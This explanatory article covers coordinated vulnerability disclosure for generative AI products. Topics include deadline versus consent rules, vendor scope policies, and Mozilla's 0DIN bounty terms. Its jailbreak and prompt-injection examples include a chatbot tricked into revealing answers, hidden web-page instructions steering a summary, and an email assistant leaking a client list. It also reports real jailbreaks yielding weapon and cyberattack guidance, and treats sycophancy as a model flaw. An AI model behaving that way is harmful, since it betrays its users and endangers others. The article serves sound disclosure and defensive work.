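# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for generative AI products: when researchers need the vendor's consent to publish

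## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a software flaw privately so that the people responsible for the software can fix it before the public learns of it. The parties agree on the terms, or one of them announces the terms in advance. The practice developed around operating systems, browsers and servers. Companies that sell generative AI products (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) have since adopted much of its vocabulary and some of its rules. The rules on publication matter most to the person who found the flaw. Some programs let researchers publish after a set time even if the company objects, while others require the company's permission.

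### From report to advisory

The researcher is whoever finds the flaw and reports it. The vendor is the company or project responsible for the affected product. A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between them and manages the timetable, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. The public, which runs the software, is usually told last. CERT/CC's *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a loop in which someone who has found a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

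In an ordinary case, a researcher notices that a program for unpacking compressed files can overwrite documents it should leave alone, and she writes to the vendor's security address. The vendor reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is, which security teams call triage. It then writes and releases a patch and publishes an advisory, which tells users what was wrong and how to get the fix.

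Many cases need only the researcher and the vendor. When a vendor stops answering, some researchers warn the vendor and then publish, while others ask CERT/CC for help, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can also help when the vendor has threatened earlier researchers with lawsuits. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests asking the coordinator to act as a neutral party or to relay the report without the researcher's name.

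When CERT/CC receives a report, it checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid ones because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, the period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw from the public. During the embargo, the vendor develops a patch and, where possible, shares it privately with "downstream" vendors, whose own products contain the faulty code. CERT/CC or the vendor assigns the flaw a CVE ID, a number in a public catalogue of known flaws. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows its draft advisory to the vendor and the researcher for comment. Then everyone publishes, usually on the same day.

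*Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), an advisory CERT/CC released on 16 November 2026, describes a real flaw similar to the imagined one, in which archive tools and other programs could overwrite protected files on Apple computers. Several vendors had assigned CVE IDs and issued patches.

Under CERT/CC's terms, a researcher who submits a report agrees by default to follow CERT/CC's timetable and accepts its final say over what appears on its own site. But she still owns the information and may publish it herself at any time.

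### Full, non- and coordinated disclosure

Researchers have not always agreed that the vendor should be told first. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, often including code that demonstrates the flaw, and sometimes without telling the vendor. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* gives the case for it: customers learn the full extent of the problem, can defend themselves and can press the vendor to act, and other researchers can check the finding. The drawback is that attackers get the same information at the same time, perhaps months before a patch exists.

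Non-disclosure is the opposite policy, in which nobody tells the public about a flaw in the hope that attackers will not find it on their own. Some vendors prefer it because it protects trade secrets and spares them bad press. It is hard to tell whether it works because, as CERT/CC points out, the flaws are hidden from anyone who might count them.

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report and ends with publication, but it does not specify how much detail to publish. For example, a researcher may hold back the demonstration code for a while so that users have time to install the patch.

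People used to call this "responsible disclosure". Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to standardize the term in February 2002, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired without becoming a standard. Calling it responsible to wait for the vendor implies that a researcher who publishes after a year of silence is irresponsible, whatever the vendor did. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a sourced history of disclosure terms, quotes CERT/CC's objection that "responsible" is "a matter of opinion", and dates Microsoft's switch to "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" to 22 July 2010. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* still uses the older word, as does the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

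### How deadlines came in

Carnegie Mellon set up CERT/CC in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted the early internet. By 2000 CERT/CC had a reputation for secrecy. Government Technology quoted Russ Cooper, who ran the NTBugtraq mailing list, on the "constant belief" that CERT/CC knew of flaws and told only the vendor. By contrast, the security firm SecurityFocus often posted working attacks while still trying to reach the vendor.

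Two disclosure policies from October 2000 were compromises. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy released the second version of his RFPolicy, which gave vendors five working days to respond to a report and expected them to stay in contact after that, but set no deadline for a fix. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed, unless circumstances such as active attacks justified a different date.

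The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), founded in 2005, took longer to set a deadline. It buys reports from independent researchers about flaws in many companies' products, and Childs (2023), in *Adventures in Disclosure*, called it the largest bug bounty not tied to one vendor. For years, ZDI waited for a patch before publishing. After Google set a 60-day deadline for the flaws it found, ZDI set a six-month deadline. Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* reported that ZDI did so because some vendors had grown too comfortable with an open-ended arrangement. ZDI later cut the limit to 120 days.

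In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in Google's own software and other companies'. The team formalized a 90-day disclosure deadline the following February. Project Zero (2019) explained that it chose a deadline because its researchers had let vendors pick the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes had taken over six months while some had never come. The team says deadlines have led to faster fixes since then, but that claim needs separate evidence.

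### The deadlines now in force

CERT/CC still gives vendors 45 days before it publishes a vulnerability. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts from the initial report, while its guide for researchers counts from the first attempt to contact the vendor. The two dates should be close, since CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as it can. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn downstream vendors, sends a reminder and publishes. It shortens the period when attackers are already using the flaw and extends it when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It also negotiates dates with vendors and sometimes decides not to publish, so the 45 days are best understood as a strong default. CERT/CC says it does not move faster because 45 days is already hard for a large organization.

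Project Zero's rule is newer and much more rigid. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. It starts when Project Zero sends the report, so a vendor can't delay publication by ignoring it.

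The rule replaces Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Under that policy, if a vendor patched a flaw within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing, to give users time to install it. A flaw patched on day 83 therefore became public on day 113, and one patched on day 47 became public on day 77. Under the new rule, both would become public on day 90.

Silvanovich attributes the change to AI. Large language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out what a patch repairs, so the 30 days after a patch offered what she calls "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero also finds more flaws because of the models, several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Arguing with each vendor over whether a flaw counts as fixed was becoming unmanageable. The vendors that Project Zero consulted warned that an immediate cut would expose users while companies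 were still speeding up their repairs, so the shorter periods are being phased in.

Few exceptions to Project Zero's deadline remain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under Google's general policy, which sets a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may publish early if others have made the details public, and will do so if the vendor asks. The policy gives vendors no right to a delay, though the team can make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware. It is less clear what happens when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, because Project Zero stated in 2025 that it would then publish the details immediately, but the new list of exceptions does not include this case. Since July 2025, the team has also been testing early notice, in which it waits no more than about a week after reporting a flaw to publicly name the vendor, the product and the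 date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025).

The Zero Day Initiative explains how it handles unresponsive vendors in more detail than the other two. If a vendor has not acknowledged a report after five business days, ZDI tries again. After five more, it may go through an intermediary. If every reasonable attempt has failed, it may publish fifteen business days after the first contact. A vendor that responds gets 120 days. After that, if the vendor has stopped responding or cannot give a reasonable explanation for the missing fix, ZDI publishes a limited advisory with advice on protection. The "reasonable explanation" condition gives vendors some leeway that Project Zero does not, but ZDI alone decides whether to grant an extension, and it rarely does. If an earlier patch did not work, the vendor gets only 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the severity of the flaw. ZDI also promises that no flaw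 it has bought will be "kept quiet" because a vendor does not want to deal with it.

These periods are getting shorter elsewhere too. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2026 essay from the disclosure project disclose.io, still described 90 days as the figure the industry had converged on. By November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) had set periods of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting on 1 January 2027, with an outside coordinator contacted after 15 days without a response. Those terms cover flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not what outsiders may publish about Anthropic's own models.

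### Deadline or permission?

All of these are deadline rules, which let the researcher or coordinator publish after a set time, whether or not the vendor agrees. Under a consent rule, nobody may publish until the vendor gives permission. The argument for consent is that the vendor knows best when its users are safe, and that publishing before a fix helps attackers. The weakness is that a flaw stays secret permanently if the vendor never fixes it or never replies.

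disclose.io, which writes standard terms for disclosure programs, sorts those terms into types. In its version of coordinated disclosure, a researcher may share the details once the vendor has fixed the flaw and given permission, or once a clearly stated time has passed since the report, whichever comes sooner. Under discretionary disclosure she must request permission and wait for an explicit yes, and no date releases her. Under non-disclosure she may not discuss the flaw, or even the program's existence, whatever the vendor does. disclose.io considers non-disclosure inappropriate for an ordinary reporting channel.

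Bugcrowd, a company that runs reporting programs for vendors, helped launch disclose.io in 2018 and uses the same names. But Bugcrowd's *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor* omits the option of publishing after a stated time, so coordinated disclosure requires both a fix and the program owner's permission. Read literally, this is stricter than Bugcrowd's discretionary disclosure, which requires only permission. Project Zero has used "coordinated" in a similar sense, for arrangements where the vendor always sets the date. A researcher who sees "coordinated" in a program's terms therefore still has to check whether the terms set a date and what happens when it passes.

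Programs that pay researchers for vulnerability reports commonly require the vendor's consent to publish. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports, without giving a count, that most bug bounties still use this discretionary model. Some researchers avoid these programs for that reason. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm VulnCheck works to a 120-day deadline, grants no extensions and refuses to join programs that prohibit publication.

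### Bounties, contracts and two kinds of AI flaw

A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) is a published channel for reporting flaws, with rules for using it. Unlike a VDP, a bug bounty pays for valid reports. Netscape announced the first well-known bounty in 1995, for a test version of its browser. Later programs such as ZDI bought reports about many vendors' products. Bugcrowd and HackerOne, both founded in 2012, let each vendor run its own bounty. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* introduced 0DIN, a bounty for flaws in AI models themselves.

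A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone to share specified information. If a vendor wants a researcher to stay silent, an NDA can make silence a legal duty, so CERT/CC advises researchers to consider the legal effect of an NDA before they report anything. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* also says that researchers may not require a vendor to sign an NDA before receiving a report.

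Safe harbor is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers, or act against their accounts, over research that follows its stated rules. Researchers want it because most anti-hacking laws predate the idea of hacking for good, and vendors have used them to suppress honest research, as disclose.io explains in *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*. The promise covers only claims the vendor controls. It can also depend on the publication rule, so a researcher who publishes too early may lose the protection.

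In AI, a jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, a school's tutoring chatbot might be meant to give hints but never answers. If a pupil asks for a short story in which a teacher reads out the solution to question four, and the chatbot writes the story with the solution included, the pupil's request is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, and Transluce counts these among the security vulnerabilities it reports to developers before publishing.

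In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions contained in material it reads, against its user's interest. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a web page about baking bread. The page contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, for AI systems to recommend one brand of flour, and the summary praises that brand. The user typed nothing unusual and can't tell why the brand appeared.

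## Which flaws in AI products do vendors accept as vulnerabilities?

Every disclosure program has a scope, which defines the products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. Scope matters before deadlines and consent because a program's other promises usually apply only to findings within it. A researcher whose finding is out of scope earns no bounty, may have no one at the company assigned to read her report, and may lose safe harbor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that testing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that safe harbor may not clearly cover such testing when a program excludes jailbreaks.

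In its bounty terms, xAI (now SpaceXAI) excludes flaws in its models and directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Without an agreed embargo or a promised fix, a researcher in that position has to decide alone what to publish and when.

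### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025, last revised January 2026), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from nine product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, ranging from model providers to coding assistants, and counted each company once. They looked for each company's policy on bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish a security contact, and then checked the company's own site. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a VDP, and the rest gave only an email address or a similar contact.

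The researchers split the 168 documents they found into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. Two of the researchers separately labeled 100 passages from those vendors' policies and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). One of them then labeled the remaining 322 passages.

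The table gives their counts for eight kinds of flaw. Each count covers only the policy statements that put that flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Someone reaches data they should not see | 9 of 9 |
| Authorization | Someone acts without the required permission | 8 of 8 |
| Model extraction | An outsider copies a private model | 9 of 10 |
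| Data poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data | 6 of 7 |
| Prompt injection | The system obeys instructions in material it reads | 10 of 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | The model produces unsafe content | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreaking | A user gets past the model's safeguards | 3 of 11 |
| Hallucination | The model presents something false as fact | 1 of 7 |

The acceptance rates in the last column exclude vendors whose policies don't mention the flaw, and most policies don't mention jailbreaks. The 27% rate for jailbreaks therefore represents only three of the 264 vendors.

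Vendors nearly always accept a flaw when the policy describes it as a breach of ordinary security, in which someone sees data or takes an action they shouldn't. They are less consistent about flaws with AI-specific names and about bad content. Piao and colleagues argue that if a flaw leaks customers' data, the vendor should pay to fix it whether the attacker used a faulty database query or a prompt. A report titled "client emails exposed" therefore probably has a better chance of being accepted than one titled "prompt injection", even if both describe the same flaw.

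The study sorts vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws, though eight of them, including OpenAI at the time, offered only a separate channel that paid nothing. The 115 "silent" vendors have a policy or contact that never mentions AI, although 49 of them use a bounty platform whose form lets the researcher pick an AI category. The study labels the remaining 103 "restrictive", which is a little misleading because 96 of them have no channel and only seven refuse AI reports. A proactive vendor may still exclude jailbreaks, as Google does, even though it is in the small group the study rates as most supportive.

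Many policies give no guidance on publication. Piao and colleagues found a disclosure guideline in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of those that did not. Counting companies with no policy, only about a third of the 264 vendors publish such a guideline, and this figure does not separate deadline rules from consent rules. The gap was much wider for safe harbor, a promise of legal protection for researchers, which appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

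None of this establishes how vendors treat the reports they receive. Cursor, the AI coding tool maker, patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code, even though its policy never mentioned AI. A vendor could also list a flaw as in scope and then dispute every report of it. The researchers could not see private bounties or internal testing, and their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI launched new programs.

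### Are jailbreaks vulnerabilities?

When vendors explained why they excluded an AI flaw, eight said that researchers could not show enough impact and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Google explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google's 2023 scope table had made the same distinction, accepting a hidden prompt injection that altered a victim's account and rejecting a jailbreak in the user's own session.

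The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session suits a chatbot that a user has talked into swearing, but not a model that helps someone make a weapon, because that puts other people at risk. In June 2026, US officials received reports that researchers had jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, apparently to extract information useful for cyberattacks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, so the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model and the company cut off public access.

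Poor reproducibility is another common objection. The same prompt can get different answers from closely related models, or from one model on different days. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who cannot tell whether they are testing wrongly, the report is mistaken, or the behavior appears about once in a hundred attempts. The difficulty is real, but it applies just as much to prompt injection, which Google accepted. A vendor can also set a reproducibility threshold. When OpenAI (2026) announced its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, it asked that reported prompt injections hijack a user's AI agent at least 50% of the time.

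The vendors' strongest argument is that jailbreaks have no single fix. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and Brown and Jaycox doubt that anyone can fully prevent them. Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI reward program in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google considered a bounty the wrong format for content problems and directed people to the reporting buttons in its products.

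Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's thumbs-down button and legal complaint form. The thumbs-down brought no acknowledgement, and neither tool had a place to describe the method that produced a harmful answer. Both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. That makes reporting more urgent, but it also supports Google's point about how many jailbreaks there are.

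Part of Google's case for excluding jailbreaks concerns payment more than reporting. Google rewards whoever reports a flaw first, and its staff struggle to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. This difficulty justifies care with bounties but is a weak argument against having a proper reporting channel, since a VDP offers no reward. Brown and Jaycox themselves accept that jailbreaks do real harm and say that researchers have consistently asked Google to include them.

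Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute lean towards the critics' view. In September 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that both thought bounties for bypassing safeguards could help, much as vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software.

Vendors have also begun to grade jailbreaks by severity, as they do software flaws. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic observed that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It proposed a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The score depends on how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. Quartz (2026) named Google among the companies working on the scale, although Google's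 own bounty excludes jailbreaks.

Harmful output in general, such as abuse or misinformation, raises a wider question about what a vendor owes its users. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop improving the spelling of an abusive letter. However, of the incidents in a public database that they matched to vendors, 41% involved discrimination, toxicity or misinformation, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41%. The researchers do not call for bounties to cover these problems, but they recommend that vendors at least track them through a dedicated safety channel.

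### Replacing "vulnerability" with "flaw"

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that the term "vulnerability" is too narrow for AI. In the CVE catalogue, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men may not meet that definition, because there may be no attacker and no leaked data. The paper proposes the word "flaw" for any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of a model's design.

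To make that testable, a vendor would have to write down what it intended. Many developers already publish a model card, which describes a model's uses and limits. Under the proposal, the card would cover the whole product, including any filters around the model, and state the product's purpose, its expected performance and the problems the vendor does not plan to fix. In one sample statement, the vendor promises images free of demographic bias. If a researcher then showed that the product drew nearly all doctors as men, she could report that as a flaw.

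A single bad output usually proves little, because people expect models to make mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email is working normally, but a repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. The researcher would therefore submit her examples and explain how they contradict the model card. The vendor would check whether the examples support the claim, then decide whether the behavior violates the card. It could reject the report if the examples were unrepresentative.

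In ordinary CVD, a researcher whose report is rejected can only publish and argue her case. With an AI model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a set of bad answers is typical or hand-picked, and the vendor may hold the only data that would settle the question. Cattell and colleagues would let the researcher appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data and overrule the rejection. If the dispute was about a common use that the card did not cover, the panel could also decide that the problem warranted public disclosure, giving the researcher a way to publish without the vendor's consent.

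The weakness is that the vendor writes the card and can reduce its exposure by promising less. For example, another sample statement describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections are out of scope. The proposal partially addresses this with a "common use" clause, which requires the card to cover any purpose for which enough people use the model. The proposal does not specify how many people are enough.

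The proposal was tried at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants filed 200 reports against the model card of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the reports failed at the first stage of review. Many contained a single prompt that had produced something harmful, but the reviewers wanted evidence of systematic failure, for which they paid $500. On the first day they also paid $50 for interesting single prompts, but by evening they had stopped paying for single jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. The change frustrated one security engineer, who then learned to document broader failures and left with $2,350. Paying for evidence of systematic failure instead of single prompts might also ease Google's problem with duplicate reports.

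Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The reviewers then changed the card to rule out legal advice, which warned users but did not stop the model from giving it. The reviewers came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, so the event did little to test how an independent panel would work.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw more broadly, as anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or similar effects. Including implicit policies makes it harder for a vendor to escape a report by leaving a promise out of its card. On the paper's reporting form, people state whether the flaw has already caused harm, which makes it an incident, and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The second answer helps to separate vulnerabilities from hazards, the term safety engineers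 use for conditions that could lead to harm.

### Three sample findings

Suppose an AI office assistant reads incoming email, and hidden instructions in a stranger's message make it send him a client list. This is an application vulnerability under almost any definition, because the company has lost confidential data. OpenAI's safety bounty covers such leaks if the attack meets the 50% threshold, and SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems. Google's position is less clear. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope, but Longpre and colleagues found three of Google's four categories of prompt attack in scope, with content violations sent elsewhere. In either case, the researcher has good reason to put the lost client list at the top of her report.

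Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that makes a model answer dangerous biology questions. Whether this model vulnerability is accepted depends on which program she can get into. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, but its private biology program pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge, as OpenAI announced when it doubled the reward. At Google the finding would be out of scope. Anthropic's newer channel for Fable 5 takes cyber jailbreaks, so a biology one would not fit. 0DIN also buys flaws in models. Under the Cattell proposal, the finding would count as a flaw if the vendor promised in the model card that the product refused such requests. A jailbreak that works across many questions already provides much of the evidence of a pattern.

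The third finding is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A tutoring chatbot answers 200 mathematics questions correctly, but when the researcher says she thinks each answer is wrong, it abandons 70 of them. There is no attacker and no stolen data, so the CVE definition does not apply. Google's program excludes "alignment issues", which probably include sycophancy. OpenAI considers unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy. Sycophancy would probably fail the second test because the remedy may be to retrain the model.

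Under the Cattell proposal, 70 failures on 200 questions would be a reportable flaw if the tutor's card promised reliable answers. The vendor could object that the questions were unrepresentative, and the panel could ask for the vendor's data. The finding would be classed as a hazard on the FLARE-AI form, or as an incident once a pupil had been harmed. Today the researcher might find no program that would accept her report. She would then have no embargo to observe, and publishing the result would give attackers little they could use.

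## How does 0DIN take a report from submission to publication?

A researcher whose jailbreak falls outside the vendor's own program may still be able to sell it to 0DIN, the 0Day Investigative Network. Mozilla launched 0DIN in June 2024 to buy reports of flaws in other companies' AI products. 0DIN pays the researcher, contacts the vendor and eventually publishes an advisory. The vendor can't veto publication. But if the flaw is in the model itself, 0DIN doesn't commit to a publication date, and the researcher has to stay silent until it publishes.

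### A broker for AI flaws

0DIN follows the example of brokers that buy reports about ordinary software. In 2002, the security firm iDefense opened the first public bounty to cover flaws in any vendor's products. The Zero Day Initiative, which now gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, followed in 2005. Mozilla contrasted these brokers with HackerOne and Bugcrowd, where reports go straight to the vendor. In 2024 it complained that AI companies on those platforms paid for defects in the software around a model but not in the model itself. Some had run bounties for their models, but only temporarily.

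Using a broker changes who can require a researcher to keep a finding private. In a vendor's own bounty, the researcher accepts the vendor's terms, which may require its consent to publish. If she sells to 0DIN, her agreement is with Mozilla, not the vendor. But 0DIN can't waive a vendor's legal claims against her, and its terms contain no safe harbor.

### What 0DIN buys

0DIN's current terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, cover widely used models and applications, both commercial and open source. A model vulnerability must lie in the model, not in the software around it. An application vulnerability must start with a prompt injection and end in something unauthorized, such as a leak of private data.

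The table combines the starting severities in those terms with the prices in 0DIN's *Program Scope*. For application vulnerabilities, the last column gives the maximum for the highest severity listed.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Starting severity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | The model reveals its hidden instructions | Low | $100 |
| Guardrail jailbreak | The model produces content it should refuse | Low to high | $500–$1,000 |
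| Interpreter jailbreak | Code escapes the model's restricted environment | Medium | $2,500 |
| Content manipulation | Someone plants false or harmful material in what the model reads or writes | High | $5,000 |
| Weights and layers disclosure | An outsider gets enough of a private model to copy it | Severe | $15,000 |
| Application: read | The product leaks data | Low to medium | Up to $2,500 |
| Application: write | The product changes data without permission | Medium to high | Up to $5,000 |
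| Application: execute | The product runs an attacker's code or commands | High to severe | Up to $15,000 |

0DIN's terms and scope page are somewhat inconsistent about rewards. The terms set the minimum at $500, but the scope page lists $100 for prompt extraction and then appears to exclude it for every model listed. Under the terms, a jailbreak can also be rated high severity, which would pay up to $5,000, while the scope page lists at most $1,000. All bounties are discretionary, so the estimate a researcher gets for her own finding is a better guide than either document.

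Some models have further exclusions. For instance, 0DIN won't buy jailbreaks that make Anthropic's Claude models discuss making illegal drugs, and for xAI's Grok 4 it also excludes copyright violations.

On 26 March, Eddings (2026) announced two larger changes in *0DIN Expands*. 0DIN began accepting flaws in 29 AI agents, products that act on a user's behalf by browsing, editing files or running code. It also stopped buying jailbreaks that work for only one kind of forbidden content. Researchers now have to show that a jailbreak works for at least two kinds, such as weapons and copyrighted books. Eddings reasons that a jailbreak limited to one topic probably exploits a narrow gap in the model's training, which the vendor can patch, while a broader one points to a structural weakness.

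0DIN scores jailbreaks with a formula it calls the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF):

JEF score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of vendors affected and M the share of models. R measures how well the jailbreak adapts to other kinds of content, and F measures how good and useful the forbidden output is. Suppose a jailbreak affects half the vendors and 40% of the models, and scores 0.5 for R and 0.8 for F. Its total is 5.75 out of 10. If it affected only a tenth of the vendors and a tenth of the models, the total would fall to 4.3.

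The formula therefore favors jailbreaks that affect several vendors. These are also likely to take the longest to fix everywhere, and 0DIN waits for mitigation before it publishes a model vulnerability.

0DIN assesses agent flaws separately, based on what the attacker can do, how much damage follows, how many products are affected and how much the victim has to do. An attack that needs no action from the victim rates highest. 0DIN pays nothing if the victim has to paste the attacker's prompt into the agent.

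### From abstract to payment

After creating an account, a researcher can start by submitting an abstract that describes the finding in general terms and lists the affected models. 0DIN recommends this step but doesn't require it. Within three business days, 0DIN replies with a likely price range and says whether the finding is in scope. The researcher then decides whether to send the details. This protects the researcher a little, because once 0DIN has read a jailbreak, it already has most of what it would be paying for.

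0DIN tries to validate a full report within two weeks and promises to tell the researcher early if a complex one will take longer. She must keep the details confidential during validation, a period the terms set at two weeks. The terms don't specify whether she must stay silent if validation takes longer. They also make no exception for the vendor, so she apparently can't warn the vendor herself during that time.

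A researcher who reports a flaw to the vendor first probably can't sell it to 0DIN, which buys only flaws that are "original, unreported / non-public". In practice, she has to choose between the vendor's channel and 0DIN before she tells anyone the details.

If 0DIN wants the finding, it signs a contract with the researcher and commits to submitting payment within 30 days of the agreement. The researcher can stay anonymous in the published advisory but must give Mozilla government photo identification and a US tax form. Researchers can donate the payment to any of 21 listed charities. Employees and contractors of the affected vendor are ineligible, as is anyone in a country on the US sanctions list.

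The contract extends the researcher's duty of confidentiality "through the coordinated public disclosure date". She owes that duty to 0DIN, so the vendor can't release her from it by agreeing to early publication. After that date, the public terms don't stop her from publishing her own account, although the contract could add conditions.

If a researcher doesn't reach a contract, her duty of silence under the public terms ends with validation, and she can then go to the vendor or publish. But she gave Mozilla permission to use her report when she submitted it. That permission covers "all submissions", which on its face includes those 0DIN never pays for.

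0DIN pays for some duplicate reports. When two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they split the bounty, so two equally good reports of a $5,000 flaw would earn $2,500 each. If one report is better, 0DIN bases the split on the weaker report's value and pays the other researcher a supplement, but it doesn't explain in its terms how it calculates the supplement. For a low-severity flaw, the first person to report it gets the full bounty, the second gets 50%, the third gets 20%, and later reporters share only the credit. With a $500 bounty, the first three would get $500, $250 and $100.

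Like Google, 0DIN has to judge whether two jailbreaks are the same, but the second researcher loses less if it makes a mistake because she usually still gets something.

### When the vendor finds out

0DIN contacts the vendor only after it has a contract with the researcher. It looks for a security contact on the vendor's website and, if it finds none, tries standard addresses such as security@ and support@. The first message contains an overview, and the vendor can then opt in to receive the full report.

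The terms set no deadline for sending that first message. If a researcher submits a report on 1 February, 0DIN validates it on 15 February and they sign a contract on 22 February, the vendor learns of the flaw at least three weeks after 0DIN does. CERT/CC, by contrast, forwards reports to vendors as soon as it can. If the researcher and 0DIN never agree on a contract, 0DIN has not committed to notifying the vendor.

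Sending an overview first probably helps with vendors that don't treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, because they can decline the details without a dispute over scope. A vendor that declines still can't forbid publication, but it may be less able to fix the flaw.

### Two publication rules

0DIN publishes application vulnerabilities on a deadline. If it fails to reach the vendor after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days. If it does reach the vendor, it allows up to 120 days for a fix and then publishes. The terms contain no procedure for extending that period.

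Suppose 0DIN first contacts a vendor on 1 March. If the vendor never answers, the two weeks of attempts end on 15 March, and publication follows by 14 April. If the vendor does answer, the deadline depends on when the vendor's time starts, which the terms don't specify. If it starts on first contact, the vendor has until 29 June. If it starts when the vendor replies, a reply on 15 March would move the deadline to 13 July.

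A vendor that answers promptly therefore gets 76 more days than one that stays silent, which is a sensible incentive. A vendor can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring its email or by replying and then refusing a fix. But 120 days is generous by current standards, since Project Zero and Anthropic are both moving to 30 days for at least some flaws.

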